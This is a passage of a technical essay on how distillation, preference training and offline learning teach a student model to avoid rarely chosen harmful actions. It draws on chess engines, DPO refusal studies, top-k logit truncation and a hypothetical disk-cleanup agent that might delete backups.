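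The same thing happened in training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each request. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on test requests.

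Similarity between the two answers predicts the problem if the measure of similarity is the right one. With $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, Razin and colleagues define the score

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\|S^+\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and training on pairs with higher scores caused more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was not a useful predictor of displacement.

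Filtering the pairs to keep only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding an ordinary hard-label loss on the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Training on a separate set of human-rated answers also caused no displacement.

For the disk agent, these results favour comparing deletion with a clearly different command, such as clearing the cache. But the agent may most need a closer comparison, between deleting old logs and deleting old backups. Filtering could discard that pair, although the similar wording need not be a problem if the model already represents the two commands differently. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still contain useful information. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and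 the rejected one less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the measure used to keep the student close to the original model.

Furuta and colleagues argue that displacement isn't necessarily a defect in open-ended writing, because a model may have to move away from both answers in a pair to find better ones. That argument is weaker when the aim is avoidance, because no rater has checked the new answers. A student can learn from a rejection that deleting the backups is bad and still shift some of that action's probability to wiping the unfamiliar volume. Soft labels don't have this problem, since they specify a probability for every option.

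### Learning from unwanted demonstrations

In robotics, the rejected item is often a whole run. For example, people can easily collect recordings of cars running red lights, but scoring every moment of driving for safety is harder. The trainer usually has a few unwanted runs and a large unlabelled collection of good and bad runs. Plain behavioural cloning on that collection copies both.

SafeDICE, a 2023 method, uses the unwanted runs to estimate how often a safe policy would meet each situation and take each action, then imitates that policy. It assumes that every unlabelled run is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

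*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) first trains a model to estimate how risky each step is. A run of 40 commands may be unwanted because of only one of them, and the label doesn't identify which. The model gives every step a risk score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores for each run. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry formula to give groups of unwanted runs a higher average score than groups of unlabelled runs. The comparison uses groups because any single unlabelled run may be unsafe. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled runs is safe, a group of $K$ contains at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$, which is 99% when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $K$ is 20. The student then clones the unlabelled runs, with less weight on those with high estimated risk. On simulated robots, its median safety performance was 3.7 times better than the best rival method's.

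*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows the unlabelled runs to have any level of risk. The student imitates those runs while keeping its expected future cost below a limit, so it can learn to avoid a step that leads to trouble later. It outperformed the best rival by a factor of nearly 2.8. In both methods, a step's cost reflects how typical the step is of unwanted runs, so a common minor violation could get a higher cost than a rare disaster.

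Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use good runs as well as bad ones. Let $d$ describe how often the student takes each action in each situation, and let $d_G$ and $d_B$ do the same for the good and bad runs. The student minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_B)$$

The first term keeps the student close to the good runs, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex when $\alpha$ is at most 1, which makes it much easier to optimise.

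For a single decision with $\alpha=0.5$, the best $d$ is proportional to $d_G^2/d_B$. The following invented numbers for the disk agent assume that the good runs contain a few mistakes.

| | Clear cache | Compress logs | Delete backups | Wipe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Bad runs | 30% | 10% | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| Student | 83.4% | 12.7% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The student deletes the backups in about one case in 15,000, while the good runs include that mistake in one case in 100. But the student wipes the volume almost four times as often as the good runs, because the bad runs hardly ever include that mistake.

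Poor coverage also causes failures in experiments. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE exceeded the safety limit on 20 of 38 tasks because its unwanted runs didn't cover enough of the ways to be unsafe. Three methods trained with the true cost of each action stayed within the limit on 30, 34 and 35 of the tasks, though they earned noticeably less reward. This supports teaching the size of the harm where somebody can measure it. Unwanted runs are easier to collect, but the student mainly learns to avoid the mistakes they contain.

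### Inferring a rule from what experts never do

A trainer with no bad examples can try to infer the rule the expert follows. Inverse constraint learning does this from safe demonstrations and a known reward. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes constraints as forbidding "highly rewarding behavior that the expert nevertheless chose not to take". If the reward is free disk space, deleting the backups would earn a lot of it, so an expert who never deletes them probably has a reason. The expert also never prints the date during a cleanup, but printing it would earn nothing, so not printing it doesn't suggest a rule.

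*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a student to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint. The outer one trains a classifier to distinguish the situations the student reaches from those the expert reaches, and this classifier becomes the new constraint. At first the student deletes the backups, the classifier picks out the resulting situations, and the next student has to avoid them. The algorithm therefore produces its own bad examples and labels them by comparison with the expert, but it needs a simulator or another safe place for the student to make these mistakes.

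The learned rule can be broader than the expert's. If a robot must not hit a tree, the expert also avoids positions from which it could no longer miss the tree. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that the method recovers this larger set of positions to avoid. The set is useful to a student that moves as the expert does, but a student with weaker brakes would have to keep further away from the tree.

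The method also depends on knowing what the expert wanted. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that earlier work assumes a fully known reward and a single type of expert. It relaxes both assumptions by grouping the demonstrations, learning each group's priorities and inferring the constraints that all the groups share. If an administrator who cares about speed and one who cares about free space both avoid deleting backups, the demonstrations from both would then count as evidence for a rule against it.

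Neither version distinguishes options the experts rejected from options they never considered, so both can make the mistake Freedman and colleagues simulated. The algorithm would rightly forbid wiping a large volume that no administrator had noticed, but it would also forbid any safe and useful shortcut the administrators had overlooked.

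## Whether the training loss makes the student learn very low scores

A student learns the very low probabilities in a soft label only if getting them wrong raises the training loss by enough to matter.

### How hard the loss pushes on each score

Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logits, $z_i$ for the student's, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ for their probabilities at temperature $T$. The cross-entropy is

$$C=-\sum_j p_j\log q_j=-\frac1T\sum_j p_j z_j+\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

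The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_i$ is $q_i/T$, so

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=\frac{q_i-p_i}{T}$$

The gradient on a logit therefore depends on the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, not their ratio. If both probabilities are tiny, the gradient is tiny, even when one is a thousand times the other.

High temperatures change this. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{x/T}$ is close to $1+x/T$. If there are $N$ options and both sets of logits average zero, the gradient becomes

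$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}\approx\frac{z_i-v_i}{NT^2}$$

This is the gradient of half the squared difference between the logits, divided by $NT^2$. Hinton and colleagues concluded that matching logits is a special case of distillation. In this limit, an option's low probability no longer weakens the gradient on its logit. Because the gradient shrinks as $1/T^2$, trainers usually multiply the soft-label loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with a hard-label loss.

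### A student that deletes the backups 400 times too often

Suppose the disk agent can clear the cache, compress the logs, do nothing or delete the backups, and the teacher's logits for these are 10, 8, 2 and −4. A student matches the first three logits but gives deleting the backups a logit of 2. At temperature 1, the teacher deletes the backups with a probability of 0.0000007 and the student with a probability of 0.0003. Over 10,000 sampled decisions, the student deletes them about three times on average and the teacher about 0.007 times.

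A second student makes the harmless mistake of putting log compression at 10 instead of 8, so it compresses the logs as often as it clears the cache. The table shows how much each mistake adds to the loss. The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are useful.

| Training loss | Deletion scored 6 too high | Compression scored 2 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, "clear the cache" | 0.00029 | 0.57 |
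| Soft label, temperature 1 | 0.00029 | 0.33 |
| Soft label, temperature 5, times 25 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Soft label, temperature 20, times 400 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| Squared error on logits | 36 | 4 |

At ordinary temperature, training on the teacher's full probabilities penalises the dangerous error no more than training on a hard label does. With the full probabilities, the harmless error adds about 1,100 times as much to the loss as the dangerous one. At temperature 5, the dangerous error adds 0.033 nats, or 0.82 after the usual multiplication by $T^2$, and it now adds more than the harmless error.

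The small gradient also makes learning slow. If each training step moves only the deletion logit, by exactly the gradient, the student needs about 940,000 steps at temperature 1 to bring its deletion rate within a factor of two of the teacher's. It needs about 680,000 with the hard label, whose target for deletion is zero, and fewer than 60 at temperature 5 with the factor of 25. A real network uses the same parameters in many situations, so it may learn to avoid deletion much sooner from examples where the error adds more to the loss.

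A developer is unlikely to notice the deletion error in the overall loss. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), small Qwen language models still had a KL divergence of between 0.43 and 0.83 from their teachers on new text after distillation. The deletion error would be less than a thousandth of that.

### Noise or knowledge

Raising the temperature makes the student copy the teacher's lowest scores (logits), which may not be worth copying. In the teacher's own training, as in the student's, an option's exact logit hardly affects the loss once its probability is almost zero. Hinton and colleagues therefore warned that very negative logits could be very noisy, but added that they might also carry useful knowledge. They treated which effect is stronger as a question for experiments.

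"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports mixed evidence. Students with at least 300 units in each of two layers recognised handwritten digits about equally well at every temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. The paper interprets this as strong evidence that ignoring the most negative logits can help a student too small to learn everything. But it judges the students by accuracy, and a small student might gain accuracy by giving up the scores that keep it from deleting backups. An intermediate temperature may still give those scores some weight. At temperature 3, with the factor of 9, the loss in the disk example is 0.23 for the deletion error and 0.47 for the compression error.

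A language model's large vocabulary adds another source of noise. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that common words such as "the" contribute disproportionately to the KL divergence over the full vocabulary, even where they are irrelevant. Many small errors on unlikely tokens can add up to a large part of the loss, but much of that part comes from words unrelated to danger.

Evidence on training with logits instead of probabilities also conflicts. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) argues that softmax obscures information in the teacher's logits, and reports that its logit-based loss consistently beat recent methods that match probabilities. It also beat plain squared error on logits, which needlessly penalises a student for shifting every logit by the same amount. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues got very poor results from squared error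 when they trained language models from scratch in *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025). Their students' loss on real text was 5.38, compared with 2.75 for forward KL and 2.81 without a teacher. Neither paper tested whether the students avoided what their teachers avoided.

### Keeping only the top tokens

Many language-model students never receive the teacher's low scores. Saving Llama 3's probability for every token in its vocabulary, at each position in a trillion tokens of text, would take 128 petabytes, according to Anshumann and colleagues. Trainers therefore often save only the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. Khanbayov and Kurban list published values of $k$ from 10 to 128.

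The kept tokens usually hold nearly all the probability. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions. It cautions that this doesn't prove the student's writing will be unaffected.

*RELAY* (2026) gives an identity that separates what truncation keeps from what it loses. Let $a$ be the teacher's total probability for the kept tokens. Then

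$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=D_{\text{total}}+a\,D_{\text{kept}}+(1-a)\,D_{\text{tail}}$$

$D_{\text{total}}$ compares how much probability the two models give to the kept tokens as a group. $D_{\text{kept}}$ compares how they divide that probability among the kept tokens, and $D_{\text{tail}}$ compares how they divide the rest among the rejected tokens. Only $D_{\text{tail}}$ distinguishes one rejected token from another. If the kept tokens hold 99.99% of the teacher's probability, $D_{\text{tail}}$ has a weight of 0.0001, so it adds very little even to the full KL.

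A common method rescales both models' probabilities over the kept tokens so that they add up to 1, which leaves only $D_{\text{kept}}$. Suppose the disk agent's trainer keeps only the top two commands, which are to clear the cache and to compress the logs. A student that gives deletion a logit of 12 would delete the backups 87% of the time. Its loss would still be zero, because the ratio between its probabilities for the two kept commands matches the teacher's.

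Khanbayov and Kurban proved that this loss does not constrain the total probability the student gives the omitted tokens. They then distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, keeping the top 256 tokens. The teacher gave the omitted tokens 2.2% of its probability. After 500 steps, the student gave them 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary. Adding the ordinary hard-label loss on the text reduced the excess to less than a quarter of its size. Most of the stray probability was on common word fragments such as "re" and "un", so the experiment shows that the student's tail was poorly controlled, not that it shifted towards harmful tokens.

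In principle, the scores missing from a list could be calculated if the list were long enough. A language model computes all its logits from one internal vector of $d$ numbers, so $d+1$ of the logits are usually enough to recover the rest. For Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, that is 4,097 logits. Every published list length $k$ that Khanbayov and Kurban checked was at least 14 times too small to do this for its teacher. A developer with access to the teacher can save the internal vector instead and recompute every score exactly.

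Other methods retain more of the tail:

- **Zero targets.** The trainer rescales only the teacher's probabilities, so every omitted token has a target of zero. The loss then pushes deletion down just as a hard label does, and it pushes down rare but useful actions in the same way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses a target of this kind to study how hidden preferences spread.
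- **A tail token.** One extra entry holds the combined probability of all the omitted tokens, which restores $D_{\text{total}}$. In the disk example, this entry would combine doing nothing with deleting the backups. A student could swap their probabilities and delete 400 times too often at no cost.
- **Random sampling.** Anshumann and colleagues draw tokens from the teacher's distribution 50 times at each position and use each token's share of the draws as its target. This typically yields about 12 different tokens, and the average target equals the full soft label.

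Their results for a 300-million-parameter student are below. Lower loss means better prediction of real text.

| Training target | Loss |
|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 2.81 |
| Top 12 tokens, zero targets for the rest | 2.87 |
| Top 50 tokens, zero targets for the rest | 2.80 |
| Top 50 tokens and a tail token | 2.77 |
| About 12 randomly sampled tokens | 2.75 |
| Full soft label | 2.75 |

Random sampling matched full distillation with very little storage. But when the teacher firmly rejects an option, sampling amounts to giving the student 50 hard labels per situation. With the probabilities in the disk example, deletion would appear in about one set of 50 labels in 27,000, with a target of 0.02, and would have a target of zero in all the other sets. The average target is right, but the student can't learn from any single set how low the teacher's score is.

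The tail token matters more when the student trains on its own text. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) used reverse KL on the teacher's top 16 tokens. With rescaled probabilities, a Qwen student gave more and more probability to the omitted tokens. It scored 68.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 77.9% when trained with a tail token. Huang and Wei observed this drift when the student was much weaker than its teacher and the loss used the teacher's top 64 tokens or fewer.

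### A missing score for tool calls

*When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) reports the closest real parallel to the disk example. Its 9-billion-parameter Qwen student had two teachers, one specialised in calling software tools and the other in answering directly. A single special token opens a tool call. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the direct-answer teacher gave this token an average probability of about 0.00000006. That teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the tool-call token on only 0.4% of prompts.

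The trainer rescaled both models' probabilities over the top 32 tokens, so the loss barely lowered the student's score for the token missing from that set. Training on the first teacher kept raising that score on prompts that needed a tool. After training, the student called tools in 14.2% of cases where it should have answered directly.

Shen and colleagues then added the teacher's exact score for the tool-call token at every position in the direct answers. Unnecessary calls fell to 3.7%. Adding a different token with a similar teacher probability left them at 13.3%, so the improvement did not come from the longer list alone. Adding the tool-call token only at the first position left them at 13.5%, because the student started its calls later in the answer. With the full correction, the student also made fewer of the calls it should have made, 79.1%, down from 91.5%.

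The experiment shows that omitting a rejected action can do real damage, but it is weaker evidence that the exact low score matters, because the student overrated the token so much that a target of zero would have pushed it down almost as hard. A model trained on ordinary hard labels made unnecessary calls in only 4.9% of cases, but it also made only 75.5% of the necessary calls.

A trainer may not know in advance which token is dangerous. Shen and colleagues also tried combining the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's, which adds any token that the student rates highly and the teacher doesn't. This cut unnecessary calls to 7.4% and kept 87.0% of the necessary ones. It used about 39 tokens per position and made each training step take 16% longer. *SWE-OPD* (2026) also successfully distilled coding agents using the student's top 128 tokens. Such lists include actions that the student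 is fairly likely to take, but they can still miss one that it would take once in 100,000 decisions.

### Forward and reverse KL

The soft-label losses in the disk example used forward KL. Reverse KL, which weights errors by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, should penalise the deletion error more. The gradients at temperature 1 are

$$\text{forward: } q_i-p_i\qquad\qquad\text{reverse: } q_i\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

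For the student that gives deletion a logit of 2, reverse KL is 0.0015 nats, about five times the forward KL, and it pushes the deletion logit down six times as hard. Reverse KL also depends more on the scores that top-$k$ lists leave out. If the teacher's probability for deletion were one in a trillion, reverse KL would rise to 0.0055 nats, while forward KL would hardly change.

Reverse KL's advantage is limited, because both gradients are proportional to the student's own probability when that is well above the teacher's. Reverse KL multiplies a tiny gradient by a logarithm, which still leaves it small. Some trainers also estimate reverse KL only from the token that the student samples, as Huang and Wei describe. The student in the disk example would then get a direct correction for deletion in about three of every 10,000 decisions.

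*ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two losses token by token. Forward KL strongly raises a token's probability when the student's is below the teacher's, and reverse KL strongly lowers it when the student's is above the teacher's.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that when a student that can't match its teacher has converged under forward KL training, its average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining KL divergence. Ordinary training on text follows the same rule, and their measurements on the OLMo 2 language models agreed with it closely. They conclude that such models tend to assign probability to text that the data would not contain. A weak student of a careful teacher would therefore tend to be less predictable than the teacher, though the theorem does not determine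 whether the extra probability goes to harmless or dangerous actions.

When Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen models into a small one on mathematics problems, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The choice of loss mattered two to three times as much as whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. In a simplified model, however, reverse KL also raised entropy when the task was too hard for the student. They note that the two losses have nearly the same gradient when student and teacher are close. For rare actions, "close" has to mean that the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is near 1. The disk student differs from its teacher by 0.0003 in total probability, but the two losses still differ by a factor of five.

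Neither loss always gives better general performance. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that papers on recent methods often report better results with reverse KL. But when Anshumann and colleagues trained students from scratch, reverse KL gave a loss of 3.37, which was worse than the loss from training without a teacher.

Training with reverse KL can also remove rare actions that a developer wants the student to keep. Suppose the teacher stops to ask an administrator 5% of the time and the student does so only 0.1% of the time. Forward KL is then 0.15 nats and reverse KL is 0.046 nats, so reverse KL penalises the loss of this safe action about a third as much as forward KL does.

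Jung and colleagues propose combining both losses and weighting them separately for each token. Their formula would put 99.8% of the weight on reverse KL for the deletion command in the disk example, and most of the weight on forward KL for an underused request for help. Their students followed instructions slightly better than students trained with either loss alone. A small GPT-2 student averaged 18.7 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 18.4 for reverse KL alone and 18.1 for forward KL alone.

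## Whether scores for untried actions mean anything

A loss that makes the student copy its teacher's lowest scores helps only if those scores are right. The teacher may give deleting the backups a low score because its training showed the consequences, or its training may never have tested that score. Hinton and colleagues feared that very negative logits might be noisy. Untested scores are noisy too, and they can also be high.

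### A teacher that scores every legal move

Chess is good for studying this because a strong program can score every legal move, including moves that no sensible player would make. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran the chess program Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. Each score estimates the player's chance of winning after the move. Most legal moves are poor, so the data contain many bad moves, each with a measure of how bad it is.

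The researchers compared three kinds of student, each a neural network with 9 million parameters. The first learned to predict Stockfish's score for a given move in a given position, and played by scoring every legal move and choosing the best. The second learned to predict Stockfish's value for whole positions, and played the move that led to the worst position for the opponent. The third was a behavioural clone, trained with Stockfish's best move as a hard label.

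| Training target | Best move chosen | Rank agreement | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

Kendall's τ measures rank agreement. It is 1 if the student and Stockfish put all the legal moves in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.259 means the student orders about 63% of pairs of moves as Stockfish does, and 0.116 means about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Elo measures playing strength, and a lead of 264 points corresponds to an expected score of about 82%.

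The clone chose the best move almost as often as the student trained on position values, but it ranked the other moves much less accurately, as expected from training on hard labels.

A position has about 29 legal moves on average, so the same games yield about 29 times as many move values as position values. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each student 40 million examples, the student trained on move values was no longer stronger than the one trained on position values. It still had the best rank agreement, although 40 million move values are enough to cover only about 1.4 million positions.

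Rank agreement measures avoidance imperfectly because it counts every pair of moves equally. If 20 of 30 legal moves lose at once, a student could rank those 20 in the wrong order among themselves and still avoid them all. Games played by the largest student, which has 270 million parameters, are more informative about serious errors. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that it usually lost to other programs because of a single tactical blunder. In one game it strongly favoured a capture that Stockfish rated as a mistake, then reversed its assessment on the next move.

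The scale of the scores also limits what a student can learn from them. The largest student sorted winning chances into 128 equal bands. Under the formula that converts Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances, the lowest band contains every move that leaves the player more than about 13 pawns behind. At the top, every forced checkmate counts as 100%, so the student sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. Merging the worst moves does little harm in chess because all losses count the same. But a disk agent with such a scale might give the same score to losing a day's work and losing every customer's data.

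The order of the methods changes with less data. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same three kinds of student on 100,000 games. The student trained on move values reached an Elo of 1521, the clone 1467 and the student trained on position values only 1078. They also trained a network to predict a series of Stockfish's best moves and the positions between them. This network reached an Elo of 1995 without training on a score for any bad move, so a student can play well without learning how bad the alternatives are.

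### The moves that Stockfish never scored

A chess program normally gives its network a list of the legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues removed the list and checked whether the student's top-ranked move, out of all 1,968 in its vocabulary, was legal.

| Training target | Standard openings | Puzzles | Ordinary games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Best move only | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

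The student that ranked legal moves best almost always chose an illegal move. Stockfish has no value for illegal moves, so that student never trained on them. The network still computes a score for any move it receives, and training had done nothing to lower the scores for illegal moves.

On two of the three sets, the student chose a legal move less often than chance would. A random choice among 1,968 moves, of which about 30 are legal, would be legal about 1.5% of the time. The student instead chooses the move with the highest score, and more than 1,900 of the scores are untested. If these varied like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would on average be about 3.4 standard deviations above their mean, so choosing the highest score tends to select a large overestimate. The student may have done better on puzzles because the correct move there often wins outright, which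 means an illegal move can't score much higher.

The clone's loss uses a softmax over all 1,968 moves, so training on a hard label lowers the probability of every other move, including the illegal moves and the second-best move. This helps explain why the clone almost always plays legal moves but ranks moves poorly. In the disk example, a student that learned values for the other three commands but none for wiping the unfamiliar volume might choose to wipe it, while a clone of a teacher that never wiped the volume probably wouldn't.

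This protection disappears if the trainer leaves the untried actions out of the softmax. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained their chess network on full move probabilities but masked the illegal moves, which made training more stable. The policy loss then has no effect on the scores of moves that are illegal in a given position, so the network needs the same mask when it plays. A developer who masked forbidden commands while training an agent and made them available afterwards would recreate the failure of the move-value student.

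A model can, however, learn both the values of moves and which moves are legal. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to list the legal moves in a position with their values. In some training examples, the number of moves requested exceeded the number of legal moves, so the correct answer stopped after the last legal one. Training could therefore correct the model for writing an illegal move, even though no illegal move was ever given a value. The model's preferred move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions that never occur in normal play.

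### Whether full probabilities would close the gap

Ruoss and colleagues suspected that the clone did badly because it was trained only on the best move, and that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. They did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from networks that learn from a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero use such networks. Each has a policy output, trained on the search's full distribution over moves, and a value output, trained to predict how the game ends.

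Either output can be used to play without a search. The policy output gives a move directly, while the value output can be used to compare the positions after each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues tested both outputs of AlphaZero and Leela, and Monroe and Chalmers tested both outputs of their own network. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested both outputs of a newer network and an older convolutional one. Elo figures are comparable only within a row.

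| Network | Policy output | Value output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Network of Monroe and Chalmers | 2347 | 2385 | 38 |
| Newer network of Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |
| Older network of Monroe and colleagues | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |

Every gap is smaller than the 264 points between the clone and the student of position values, which is what we would expect if full probabilities helped. But the value output scored higher in every case, and AlphaZero's gap was almost as large as the clone's. The comparison is also indirect, because the value output benefits from looking one move ahead, the teachers and networks differ from those in the chess study, and none of these rows includes a student trained on the best move alone. A policy output could also be stronger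 without ranking the bad moves better.

### When a low probability means "not examined"

The search's distribution over moves also doesn't reliably show which moves the search rejected. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the policy output learns from the share of visits each move received in the search. A move gets more visits if the existing network already gave it a high probability or if its predicted outcome is good. A move may therefore have a low share because the search found a refutation or because it barely explored the move.

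Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, give the rule that AlphaZero uses. At each step the search follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far, $P$ is the probability from the existing network, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose two moves have equal values of $Q$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. Unless the search adds some random exploration, the improbable move gets its first visit only after the other has had about 9,000. The searches that produced the training data for Monroe and colleagues used 600 nodes per move. A target of zero in such data may just repeat the earlier network's guess.

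A search of 600 visits in the disk example might produce these invented numbers:

| | Clear cache | Compress logs | Delete backups | Wipe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 500 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Average value found | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.0 | None |
| Target probability | 83.3% | 16.2% | 0.5% | 0% |

The search tried deletion three times and found a disaster each time. Those visits give deletion a higher target probability than wiping the volume, which the search never tried. A student trained on these probabilities would learn to avoid wiping the volume more strongly than deletion. But the search also stores each action's average value and number of visits. A trainer who saved both could use the values to teach the student how bad each action is, and keep the visit counts as a separate record of how much evidence there is.

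Mistaken low scores can also persist through later training. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, improved a strong Leela network by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, mostly through moves that the original network had ranked second or third. Training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. A move that the network never samples earns no reward, so its score cannot recover. This is useful if the low-scored action is deleting the backups, but it could also keep an agent from ever learning to ask an administrator for help.

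### Overestimated values and the conservative remedy

Stockfish could score any legal move by searching ahead. An agent trained by offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed record of past actions and their rewards, from which it has to estimate action values. A common method, Q-learning, moves the value of each recorded action towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $s'$ the next situation. The maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including actions that never appear in the record.

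Suppose the disk agent's record contains only cache clearing, worth 10, and log compression, worth 9. The network has no data on deleting the backups and estimates its value at 15, perhaps because deleting other large files earned high rewards. If logging in to the server earns nothing and $\gamma$ is 1, the value of logging in becomes 15 instead of 10, and the error passes back to earlier decisions in the same way. An agent that could act would eventually delete the backups and correct the estimate, but the backups would be lost, and an agent that learns only from the record can't correct it. Taking the maximum also tends to select overestimates, as it did with the illegal chess moves. The chess student's errors did not spread from one decision to the next, however, because its targets came straight from Stockfish.

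Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the usual loss for each recorded action $a_{\text{data}}$. In its most common form, the penalty is proportional to

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})$$

The first term pushes all the values down, especially the highest, and the second pushes the recorded action's value up. This expression equals $-\log q(a_{\text{data}})$ if $q$ is the softmax of the action values. It is therefore the behavioural cloning loss, with action values in place of logits. Adding it to value learning applies the same pressure that trained the chess clone to avoid illegal moves.

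The penalty lowers the value of an unrecorded action in proportion to its softmax probability. If the values are 10 for the cache, 9 for the logs and 15 for the backups, deleting the backups has a probability of 99%, so the penalty lowers its value strongly. Once that value has fallen to 5, the probability is 0.5% and the penalty has almost no effect. The agent now prefers both recorded commands, but nothing has moved the value of deleting the backups towards, for example, −1,000. Conservative learning can therefore correct the order of the actions without the values reflecting how much harm the worst one does.

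It also penalizes every missing action alike. If the record contains no requests for help, the penalty lowers the value of asking an administrator just as it lowers the value of wiping the volume. A student that later copies these values will avoid both actions, and the scores won't show that neither value is based on evidence. This is acceptable where the recorded actions are good enough and the untried ones might be catastrophic. Schultz and colleagues used a blunter rule of the same kind in their search. When the model's description of a position was malformed, they gave that position a value of minus infinity so that the search would never choose it.

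### Values in situations the teacher seldom reaches

A score can also be unreliable because the teacher has little experience of the situation the action leads to. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on games small enough for them to know the true result of every position under perfect play. It soon played noughts and crosses perfectly, but when they checked its value predictions for every legal position, many were badly wrong. Some squared errors were above 3.5, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. An error that large on a winning position would mean the network rated it below −0.87, which is a confident prediction of defeat.

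The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions its policy output chose the winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Neither kind of error affected its results, because perfect play rarely leads to those positions and the search corrected for the rest. A developer who judged the teacher by its results would not have noticed that its values were unreliable.

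This matters for avoidance because the more consistently a teacher avoids an action, the less its experience tests the value it gives that action. For example, the value of deleting the backups depends on what happens on a server with no backups, and a teacher that has never deleted any may never have been on such a server.

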